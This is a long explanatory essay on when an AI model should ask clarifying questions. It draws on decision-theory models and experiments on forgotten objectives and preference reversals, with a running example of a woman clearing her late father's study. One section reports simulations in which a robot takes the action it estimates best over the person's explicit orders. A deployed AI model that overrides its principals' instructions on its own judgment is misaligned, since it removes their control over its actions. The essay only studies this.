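At *p* = 0.2, the question is worth 3.2, so the assistant asks. It would otherwise have stored the papers, so the gain comes from the chance of learning that storage is unnecessary. At *p* = 0.01, the question is worth only 0.36, so the assistant recycles the papers without asking. The question's value is 36*p* when *p* is below 0.1 and 4 − 4*p* when *p* is above 0.1, so it exceeds the cost of asking only when *p* is between 1/36 (about 0.028) and 0.75. Above that range, the assistant stores the papers without asking.

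With these numbers, the belief can be quite weak. An assistant that thought one family in thirty would want such papers would ask.

But suppose the assistant's model has no variable for the notes. It then values recycling at 10 and storage at 6 whatever the answer about the notes would be, so it computes the value of asking as zero. If such notes matter in one house out of five, recycling is worth 2 on average, while asking would have been worth a net 8.2. The assistant loses 6.2 by not asking, and its own calculation shows no error.

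An assistant that has the variable but sets *p* at 0.01 would also recycle the papers, and if the true probability is one in five, it loses the same 6.2. But it is much easier to correct. If its designer raised the possible loss from 30 to 100, the question would be worth 1.06 and the assistant would ask. The woman's remark that her father wrote at the desk every night for forty years might also raise *p* above 0.028. Neither would affect an assistant without the variable.

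The formula therefore takes relevance judgments as inputs. Somebody has to decide which variables and actions to include, how likely each possibility is, and how much the woman would gain or lose. An assistant that had never thought of storage as an option, for example, would value the question differently.

The calculation also assumes that she answers correctly. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the assistant asks whether she wants "the old papers". She takes this to mean electricity bills, so even when the notes would matter to her, she says no half the time. After a "no", the probability that they matter is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so storing them is still slightly better than recycling them. The assistant would store the papers whatever she said, so the vague wording reduces the value of the question from 3.2 to zero.

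### When the assistant knows everything it could ask about

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, worked out how many questions an assistant should ask when one answer is evidence about other preferences. In their model, each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences, written as ones and zeros. Users fall into two clusters, one starting with all zeros and the other with all ones. Each preference then flips independently with a probability below one half, called the noise rate. The assistant asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets *B* of them wrong, the user's utility is *n* − *k* − *B*, so each question lowers it as much as a wrong guess does.

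The assistant maximizes average utility by using the answers to infer which cluster the user comes from, then filling in all the remaining preferences to match. With ten preferences and two clusters of equal size, an assistant that asks nothing gets half of the preferences right, for a utility of 5. Without noise, a single answer reveals the cluster and the utility rises to 9. At a noise rate of 0.1, one question still gives about 7.4. At a noise rate of one third, the answer predicts the other nine preferences so poorly that asking is no better than guessing.

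In this model, most of a question's value comes from what the answer reveals about other preferences. Park and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts emails. Users may not respond well to "Is this a polite email or not?", but they can say whether it should open with a salutation, and the answer helps the assistant guess the rest of the style. The assistant could likewise infer from the woman's remark about the desk how she feels about the papers, but only if its *n* preferences included one about the papers and it knew that people who are sentimental about a desk tend to be sentimental about papers.

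Unusual users do badly when one cluster is much larger than the other. Suppose nine users out of ten belong to the larger cluster, with six preferences and no noise. If the assistant asks nothing and assumes everyone is typical, the majority get 6 and the minority get 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, everyone gets 5. An assistant that maximises the average therefore doesn't ask, and it gets every preference wrong for one user in ten. With thirty preferences the question is worth asking, because everyone gets 29, compared with an average of 27 without it. If most people who clear a parent's house throw the papers away, the woman is in the minority, and an assistant could fail her while following the best policy for its customers as a whole.

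Park and colleagues also tried objectives that give extra weight to users who do badly, controlled by a number γ. At γ = 0, only the average counts, and as γ grows, the worst results count for more. When there is little noise, the best number of questions rises at first as γ grows. But with any noise at all, it eventually falls back to zero, because some user may be so unusual that the assistant gets every remaining preference wrong, which leaves her with a utility of zero no matter how many questions she has answered.

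Park and colleagues got a different pattern when they used real data, in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and treated answering a question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average. At γ = 5 the best number was nine, and at γ = 10 it was all ten. Questions reduced utility so little that a person who answered all ten still had a utility of 7, whereas in the original model she would have had none. How much a fair assistant should ask therefore depends heavily on how much people mind answering, which Park and colleagues admit varies from person to person.

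The assistant in the model knows all *n* preferences and how they are distributed among users. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model may have incomplete or biased data about the distribution. The assumption that the assistant knows every preference is more serious for the regress argument. If the list omits allergies, someone with a fish allergy could answer all ten questions about sushi and still get a dangerous meal.

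### Working out questions from a plan

An assistant can also start from its own plan and ask about the things the plan would change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to reach a switch and turn it off. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

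To find out which unknown features are worth asking about, the robot first works out the best plan assuming it may change all of them. That plan crosses the carpet, so the robot lists the carpet as relevant. It then works out the best plan that leaves the carpet clean. This plan moves a box and opens a door, so the robot adds both to the list. It keeps forbidding different combinations of changes until no new features turn up. The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and one door. It leaves out a third box and another door because no best plan would change them, whatever the user allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every relevant feature.

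This weakens the regress argument more than the models above do. The robot works out from its own plan that the carpet is relevant, so it doesn't need to suspect that people care about carpets. An assistant built this way would ask about the eleven boxes because its plan destroys their contents, without needing a special rule for disposing of things in bulk.

If the user will answer only one query about a few features, the robot has to choose which relevant features to ask about. Zhang and colleagues use a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice would have, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the study, recycling the papers has a largest regret of 36, because it yields −30 when storage would have yielded 6. The largest regret is 4 for storage and 1 for asking, so the assistant asks, without needing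 an estimate of *p*. The drawback is that the rule gives a one-in-a-million concern as much weight as a likely one, so the assistant would also ask about the carpet tacks if it could imagine a big enough loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. They compared it with a simpler method that adds features to the query one plan at a time. Their method's advantage was greatest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant features.

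Their robot still starts with a complete model of how its actions change the world, a list of features, and a correct list of the ones it may change. It is uncertain only about which other features it may change. The assistant in the study thought the papers were waste, and the woman had told it to clear the room, so it would probably have listed them as things it could throw away. If the designer had instead marked nothing as free, the assistant would have had to ask about the packaging in the corner as well. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, looks for a way to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. That reduces the number of questions but still requires the robot to know which side effects its plans would have.

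*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with robots that lack this knowledge. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the robot's model doesn't include the damage. The robot can't ask permission for an effect it doesn't foresee, so one proposed remedy is for it to learn from the user's feedback. That is reasonable for a rug, which somebody can clean, but the woman's papers would already be destroyed when she complained.

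### Learning a concept from the user

An assistant's *hypothesis space* is the set of things the person might want that its model can represent. A question can help the assistant choose among these possibilities, but the answer is hard to use if what the person wants isn't one of them. One way to enlarge the space is to let people introduce their own concepts.

In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani consider a buyer who wants a "safe" car. A parent may mean air bags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may mean good brakes and roll bars. Because the meaning varies by buyer, the seller's catalogue can't list "safe" as a single feature. The system instead treats it as an unknown combination of catalogue features. It asks some questions about the concept ("Do you consider this car safe?") and others about preferences ("Would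 you rather have this car or that one?"). A car's value is that of its ordinary features plus a bonus if it fits the buyer's idea of safety.

The system tries to learn only as much of the definition as it needs for a good recommendation. If it learns that a safe car must have side air bags, and no car in the buyer's price range has them, it can stop asking what else "safe" means. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani's earlier model, in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, assumed that the buyer's other preferences were already known. In the later model, the system learns those preferences and the definition together.

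In simulations with products that had 20 features, the concept involved up to five of them. Each of the five could be required, forbidden or irrelevant, which gives 243 possible definitions. After about ten questions, the best practical method reduced the buyer's actual loss to roughly 2% of the worst loss possible at the start, and it found the best product after about 30 questions on average. When the concept could involve ten features, there were 59,049 possible definitions, and 100 questions reduced the worst possible loss to about a sixth of its initial value. The buyers were programs that always answered consistently. A real person clearing a house is unlikely to tolerate 30 questions, although Boutilier and colleagues point out that they deliberately gave the system very little initial information.

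This kind of model could help with a request such as "Just be careful with anything personal." The assistant wouldn't need to know beforehand what the woman means by "personal," because it could show her a bank statement, a photograph and a page with notes on it, and ask whether each is personal. She has already supplied the relevance judgment, and her answers make it precise enough to use.

However, the assistant can define "personal" only in terms of the features it records. Suppose it records each document's age, size and whether it is printed, but ignores handwriting. Two copies of a printed report, one with her father's notes and one without, look identical to the assistant. She says the first is personal and the second isn't, and no definition built from those features can fit both answers. The designer still has to choose features that can express her concept, as well as the form that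 definitions may take.

### Missing and surplus features

Her two answers at least show the assistant that something is wrong with its model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied what happens when a robot has the wrong list of features, and whether it could notice the mistake.

In the simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The value of each action is a weighted sum of ten features, and only the person knows the weights. The person makes mistakes but is more likely to order a good action than a bad one. The robot estimates the weights from the orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the person ordered a different one. If it uses the right features, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys, because it stops following the mistaken orders.

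A robot with surplus features also did better than an obedient one, and its advantage eventually reached the same maximum, because it could learn from the orders that the extra features didn't matter. A robot with missing features could do worse than if it had obeyed, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. For example, if the woman tells the assistant to keep a pile of yellowed newspapers, but the assistant has features only for resale value and storage cost, it will tend to conclude that she has made a mistake.

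Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. The calculation for the woman clearing her father's study supports this, because a surplus variable with a probability below 0.028 never leads to a question. A designer could add a hundred unlikely concerns without making the assistant a nuisance, provided their probabilities were roughly right. But the robot in the simulation had an endless supply of orders from which to estimate the number for each extra feature, whereas the woman clears the study only once, which gives the assistant little evidence for estimating those probabilities.

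They also give the robot a way to detect missing features. If its features are complete, nearly any single order should be the best choice under some set of weights. So the robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order separately, whether the weights that best explain it would lead to the same action. If they often don't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. A robot that ran this check on its first ten orders did better than an ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

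An order to keep worthless newspapers in expensive storage would be a warning of this kind. It would give the assistant a good reason to ask, "Why do you want to keep those?", though it wouldn't show which feature was missing. The robot in the simulation can't ask, so it obeys instead. Obeying would not have helped in the study, where the woman's order was to clear the room. The test would have given no warning either, because her instructions about the date, the budget and the furniture all made sense without reference to the notes.

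### A probability for something nobody has thought of

An assistant could also allow for missing considerations before any sign of trouble. Economists have developed theories of unawareness, in which people make decisions without having thought of everything that might happen. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, modelled how people's beliefs change when they discover new possibilities, but the people in this model always believe they have thought of everything. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, removed this restriction by adding an outcome called "none of the above".

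Suppose the assistant can recycle or store the papers, and it foresees only that the woman will be pleased or annoyed. A complete description specifies what each action would lead to, so there are four descriptions. With "none of the above" as a third outcome, there are nine, and five of these contain something the assistant can't describe. If it then discovers a new outcome, such as grief, it adds this to the list and keeps "none of the above" for whatever is still missing, which makes 16 descriptions. Its sense of ignorance may shrink or grow after a discovery. Karni and Vierø observe that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas discovering atoms or the structure of DNA opened up new questions.

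In this theory, a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she had a probability of discovering something new and a utility for the unknown. A low utility reflects fear, and a high one reflects excitement. The axioms don't determine how large the probability and utility should be. The theory also takes as given which actions are available and which outcomes she already knows about.

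This suggests a reply to the problem of the missing variable. The assistant has no variable for the notes, but it could have one for "something I haven't thought of", which might give it a reason to ask, "Is there anything else I should know?"

Let *r* be the probability that some such concern exists. As before, recycling the papers is worth −30 if there is a concern and 10 if there isn't, and storing them is worth 6. Let *d* be the probability that the woman mentions an existing concern when the assistant asks an open question. If *r* is below 0.1, the assistant would recycle the papers without asking, so the question gains 36 whenever it leads her to mention a concern, because the assistant then stores them. The question is therefore worth 36*rd* on average. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, the assistant should ask when *rd* is above 1/36. At *r* = 0.05, she must mention an existing concern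 at least 56% of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

The reply therefore works under some conditions, and it also gives the assistant a reason to ask only once before getting on with the job. If *r* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.6, the first invitation is worth 1.08. If she says there is nothing else, *r* falls to about 0.02, and a second invitation would be worth only 0.74 even if it were certain to succeed.

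It still needs a value for *r*, but it can get one without knowing what the missing concerns are. A removal firm could count how often customers were upset about something that nobody had mentioned beforehand. If this happened in five jobs out of a hundred, 0.05 would be a sensible starting point. Choosing this value is still a judgment about what matters, as the regress argument requires, but a very limited one, based on experience with other customers. The estimate is also crude, because the figure may be much higher for a dead parent's house than for an office move, and the firm would have to think of separating the two before its records could show the difference.

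The assumed loss matters too. If the assistant assumed a loss of 300 instead of 30, then at *r* = 0.05 it wouldn't recycle anything without asking. The calculation also treats storage as safe from surprises, but the storage unit might be damp, or one of the boxes might contain a bill due next week. In Karni and Vierø's model, "none of the above" can follow any action, so an assistant that takes that possibility seriously has no completely safe choice.

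The weakest point is *d*. It may be high when someone is withholding a concern that she would share if invited, but the woman had overlooked the papers. If she would have thought of them only one time in five, the open invitation is worth 0.36 at *r* = 0.05, and the assistant would be right not to bother her with it.

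## Experiments on concerns people leave out until someone names them

With a 5% chance of an unmentioned concern, an open invitation was worthwhile only if the woman clearing the study would mention that concern at least 56% of the time. In experiments, students who tried to list everything that mattered to them in a big decision produced a little under half of what they later said was relevant, which suggests that 56% is a lot to expect.

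### The master-list method

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied "objectives", the things a person wants a decision to achieve. Each participant wrote down every objective that mattered to her in some decision. She then ticked the relevant items on a "master list" of about thirty possible objectives. She matched the ticked items to what she had written herself, so the researchers didn't have to guess what she meant. One broad objective of hers could match several items. Any ticked item she couldn't match was an objective she recognised but had not produced. Finally, she ranked or rated the items by importance.

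In Study 1, full-time MBA students imagined that they were choosing a business school, as they had all done recently. The 62 who completed the task correctly wrote down 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. Of the ticked items, 6.0 matched something they had written and 7.6 did not.

The omitted objectives were often important. In Study 1, 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. But they missed important objectives less often than minor ones, leaving out an average of only 1.4 of their top five.

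Study 2 used the same decision with executive MBA students, who ranked their top ten objectives a week after ticking them. Study 3 followed first-year MBA students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, got a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
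| Items ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked items they had written themselves | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked items they had missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students in Study 3 came up with 46% of the objectives they later ticked, even after thinking for a week about a decision they were actually making. The figure was 44% in Study 1, where the whole session took about 15 minutes.

These percentages could be off in either direction. Students in Study 1 wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the master list, and counting those would raise their share to about half. But the students were generous when matching. One matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an item about meeting senior managers. The method also can't detect an objective that both the student and the master list left out.

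Bond and colleagues doubt that laziness explains the results. If it did, they argue, the students who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, but list length was almost unrelated to the number of new items recognised. This isn't a strong argument, because someone with many concerns may both write down more and miss more, which would hide the effect of laziness.

They also describe a business case from the 1990s, when the disc-drive maker Seagate bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company with common objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He asked about their hopes and plans for the company, then about areas they had barely touched on, such as customers, shareholders and society. Each executive later received a written list of his or her objectives and could add to it.

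The pooled list had 39 specific objectives. The executives had named an average of 14 each (36%), and only one had named more than half. Just one executive mentioned being a good corporate citizen, although Keeney's questions covered society. When Keeney presented the full list, the group agreed that it described what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because a manager might accept a colleague's objective in a meeting without caring much about it.

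### Did the list create the concerns?

A sceptic might say that the master list suggested concerns people didn't already have. A student may tick "allows me to meet interesting people" because it sounds like something anyone would want. If so, she hadn't overlooked a concern, and the experiment measures how readily people agree with suggestions.

The students left about half of the items unticked, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. In Study 3, the researchers also emailed each student several days later and asked them to rate their chosen objectives from 1 to 9. They added a bogus objective that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", which averaged 2.9. They also added an item about communication skills from the master list, which only five students had ticked, and it averaged 4.7. The objectives that students had missed and then recognised averaged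 6.8, not far below the 7.4 for those they had produced themselves.

These ratings show that the students were paying attention and still cared about the recognised objectives days later. But the bogus objective appeared only at the rating stage, so nobody could tick it. A student who had already ticked it might have rated it higher to be consistent. A better test would have been to put several implausible objectives on the master list and count how many people ticked them.

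The week's delay in Study 2 addressed a different worry, that students who remember which objectives they thought of themselves may favour them, or may overrate the ones they missed. After a week, they would find it harder to tell the two kinds apart. The recognised objectives in their top tens had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for those they had thought of themselves, where 1 is the most important. This time, 35% of students had missed the objective they ranked first. However, the delay can't show where the objectives came from, because the students had chosen their top tens with the master list in front of them.

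Bond and colleagues add that the participants were anonymous and so had little reason to tick items just to look thorough. This argument is less convincing for Study 3, where each student received a personalised packet by email.

The checks make it unlikely that students were ticking items carelessly, but some students may have formed a preference while reading the list. Ruling that out would require a different kind of experiment.

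Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that missing objectives lead to worse decisions. A student who forgets about meeting interesting people may choose the same internship anyway, in which case a question about it would have had no value. For the woman in the study, one omission was enough to destroy the notes, but the experiments don't measure how often that happens.

### Helping people remember without a list

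An assistant with a good master list could read it out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for ways to help people who don't have such a list in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*.

They first asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said their thinking had been too narrow. One wrote, "[I] got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

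The researchers looked for the same narrowness in their earlier data by sorting each master list into four categories. In Study 1 of 2008, students produced 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, compared with an expected 1.84 and 1.36 if they had remembered equally well across categories. But the researchers picked out each student's best and worst categories after seeing the results, so some gap would appear even if students remembered objectives at random. The students' own accounts may therefore be better evidence, although people don't always know why they forget things.

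Three experiments then tested different kinds of help. In one, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added another 4.5 when given headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On the master list, they ticked an average of 21.9 items, of which 9.6 matched their original lists and another 2.9 matched their additions. The students had improved but still missed an average of more than nine objectives, and the headings may not have caused the improvement, because the students had also had a second chance to think.

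In the next experiment, 158 MBA students had one attempt at listing their objectives for choosing a school. Those who had category headings from the start wrote an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who started with a blank page, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 items on the master list. The headings helped people write more, perhaps in finer detail, without making their lists more complete.

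Other students in that experiment saw four sample objectives "to get you started", and they missed 10.8. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples concerned the reputation or ranking of the school or its faculty, so they may have kept students thinking about prestige. Part of the difference could also be an artefact, if some students didn't count the printed samples as their own when matching.

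This is a problem for an assistant that asks about a few things and relies on the person to think of the rest. The questions about the date, the budget and the furniture may have worked like the sample objectives and kept the woman thinking about the practical side of the move. If so, an open invitation would work better before the specific questions than after them. Bond and colleagues likewise advise people to write their own lists before looking at anyone else's.

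In the last experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six prompts. One was just a request to review their lists and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that research shows people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

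| Prompt | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made people add five times as many objectives as a plain request to review did. Higher targets led to even more, but headings did not reliably add to the warning's effect. Students who had just chosen an internship did no better than those still deciding.

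A warning may help a student list more objectives because it gives her a reason to keep trying when she thinks she has finished. Bond and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving, in which two groups learned a list of 36 words. One group reread the list after each attempt to recall it. The other made three attempts before each rereading, and learned the list in about the same time. Many words that people couldn't recall at first had been in memory all along, and the same may be true of the objectives a student leaves out.

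The table counts the objectives students wrote, some of which may be old ones in new words. In the dissertation experiment, 2.9 of 4.5 additions matched the master list. If the same proportion holds here, with the warning alone, students recovered about 1.8 missing objectives each. The task was also a course assignment, and students who were only asked to review a finished list may not have bothered. People with more at stake might respond better to a plain request.

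Still, the warning gives a better answer to the sceptic than the bogus objective does. These students came up with further objectives before they saw any list, so no item on a page could have suggested them. They rated the additions 7.23 for importance, compared with 7.28 for their original objectives. (The warning had told them that missing objectives are just as important, which might have pushed up the ratings.)

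### When a list looks complete

People may also fail to notice gaps in somebody else's list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a type of diagram that engineers use to organise the things that can go wrong with a system. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six main branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, plus a branch for "all other problems".

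Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report an experiment in which college students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. All the students were told that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8 failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Based on the full-diagram estimates, they should have put 46.8 failures under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 there. A third group, whose diagram left out the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7 there instead of the expected 61.1.

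Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better. Without the three branches, they put 21.5 failures under "all other problems", but by other mechanics' estimates the figure should have been 44.1. Mechanics who saw the full diagram blamed the ignition for about a quarter of all failures, so the group with the shorter diagram surely knew that ignitions fail. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

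A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found somewhat more benefit from expertise. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two other possible explanations alongside forgetting, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that a person may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to, and may put a flat battery under the starting system if the diagram has no battery branch. Credibility means that she may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes. Such trust would matter for an assistant, because a person who believes the assistant has thought of everything has less reason to search her own memory.

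"All other problems" works in the diagram much like "Is there anything else?" at the end of a questionnaire, though this is only an analogy, since estimating why cars fail isn't the same as saying what one wants. Both indicate that something may be missing, and in the fault-tree experiments this had little effect. After an assistant asks twenty sensible questions, the woman may therefore be more confident that it has covered everything and less likely to mention the papers.

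### Where the relevance judgments came from

The students recognised more than twice as many of their objectives as they had recalled. This favours clarifying questions over open invitations, but in the 2008 studies the researchers had to compile the list of concerns first, with help from former and current students. An assistant that names concerns likewise depends on whoever decides which ones to name, as the regress argument implies.

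People who write lists of concerns also forget some, as when the first master list for choosing a business school had 28 items but left out school ranking. Bond and colleagues added it for Study 2, along with alumni support and the diversity of students and faculty, because several students had written them in.

Those additions also show how to build a list without thinking of everything oneself. In the clearest example, the Seagate list, Keeney chose the broad areas to ask about, but the 39 objectives came from the executives, none of whom could have written the full list alone. An assistant, or a firm that supplies one, could likewise ask many families what they wished they had kept and use their answers to question the next family. The judgment that handwritten notes might matter would then come from asking questions, though of other people. A language model might also write such a list,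 having learned from what many people have written.

The regress argument allows for this, since each family still judges for itself what matters. But it means an assistant can start with very little and collect relevance judgments over many jobs. It is still an open practical question how many people the assistant would have to ask. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019) investigated a version of this question for public decisions in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, asking which stakeholders, and how many, a planner needs to consult.

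The warning is a partial exception to the rule that somebody else has to name the concern. The student learned from it only that her list of internship objectives was probably incomplete, and she found the missing ones herself. Bond and colleagues point out that this kind of challenge requires almost no knowledge of the decision. An assistant could say, "People usually forget about half of what matters to them at first. Can you think of three more things in the room that you'd want to keep?" So an open invitation can bring out some overlooked concerns, though a defender of the regress argument might have hoped it could not.

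The exception is limited, though. Students in the 2008 internship study had missed an average of 7.9 objectives each. If the same was true in 2010, a plain request to review recovered at most 7% of them, and the warning at most 35%. Suppose these percentages are the chances that the woman would mention an existing concern. With the payoffs used for the study, the plain request would never be worthwhile, because if a hidden concern were likely enough to justify it, the assistant would already be storing the papers. The warning would become worthwhile once the probability of a hidden concern reached about 8%. These figures come from business students, so the real thresholds could be quite different.

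A warning also can't bring out what the person never knew. With enough prodding, the woman might remember her father's notes, and a list pooled from a hundred other families would probably include papers like them. But prodding wouldn't help her find the share certificate in the atlas, and the list would help only if another family had found one in a book.

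## Experiments on preferences that form while people are being asked

The students in the master-list studies may have formed some of their preferences while reading the list. One way to check whether a person already has a preference is to ask about it in two ways that should produce the same answer. If the answers differ, at least one of them came partly from the question.

In many psychology experiments, people's answers often differ in a predictable direction when the same question is put differently. Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them, instead of reporting ones they already had. These *constructed preferences* therefore depend partly on how the question is put.

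### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the risky bet pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. A person could reasonably prefer either, but according to standard theories of choice, nobody should prefer to play the safe bet and also think the risky one is worth more money.

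In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at 12 such pairs and picked the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Lichtenstein and Slovic report the results for six of the pairs, which had no bets in common, and say the other six gave nearly identical results. In the six reported pairs, the students chose the safe bet 51% of the time, but they put the higher price on the risky bet 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the risky bet in every reported pair where they had chosen the safe one.

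In the second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. In the third, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and named each price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Type of price | Selling | Buying | Selling |
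| Money at stake | Imaginary | Imaginary | Real |
| Chose the safe bet, priced the risky bet higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the risky bet, priced the safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Choice and prices agreed | 54.4% | 60.2% | 63.1% |

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the results, because it should have made the two kinds of mismatch about equally common. Indifference doesn't explain them either. The students in the first experiment rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and their ratings were as high when they later reversed themselves as when they didn't.

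Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To set a price, a person starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The safe bet's $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but the risky bet's $16 needs a lot, and people don't adjust it enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the chance of winning. One student said that his view of the risky bet had "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

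In the third experiment, the experimenter interviewed the 11 students who had reversed themselves and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency. If mild persuasion failed, he described a "money pump". Suppose a student prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the risky bet at $7. The experimenter sells him the risky bet for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, which the student prefers, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The experimenter has both bets again and $3 of the student's money, and can start over.

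Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused and insisted that both answers reflected how they really felt. An assistant acting for either of them would have been unable to satisfy both answers, even though both were sincere and carefully considered.

### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

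In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets paid 9 chips on average, and each chip was worth 25 cents. Slovic reports that 87% of the people who chose the safer bet named a higher selling price for the other.

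Economists were sceptical, since their theories assume that people have consistent preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the result, based on 13 criticisms and possible artefacts. One was that the original experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted in their experiments. Other economists still found many reversals when they raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of participants.

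Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later found that overpricing of the risky bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. If a person priced the risky bet at $7 and the safe one at $4, they would offer her a choice between the risky bet and an amount in between, such as $5.50. If she took the cash, she had overpriced the bet, because she gave up something she had valued at $7 for less. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners, which are harder to turn directly into a price.

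The effect also appears outside gambling. In one experiment, people compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Of those asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. Slovic's explanation is that choosing encourages people to go with whatever matters most, which is easy to justify, while filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

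An assistant could run into the same problem with the father's notes. Suppose binding them costs $900 and scanning costs $150. If the assistant asks the woman which she prefers, she might choose binding because the notes matter more to her than the money. If it asks what price would make binding as good as scanning, she might say $400, and because binding costs more than that, the assistant would conclude that she wants the notes scanned. Both questions are sensible, and neither is obviously the biased one.

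Some economists eventually eliminated the reversals by using market settings in which people faced similar decisions repeatedly, got feedback, and paid heavily for being inconsistent. This may have helped people find a preference they already had, or trained them to give matching answers. Either way, it's little help to somebody who will clear her father's study once and won't find out what the other option would have been like.

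### What people already know about their preferences

Slovic begins with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire best describes how people make decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. This is a narrower claim than that nobody ever knows what they want.

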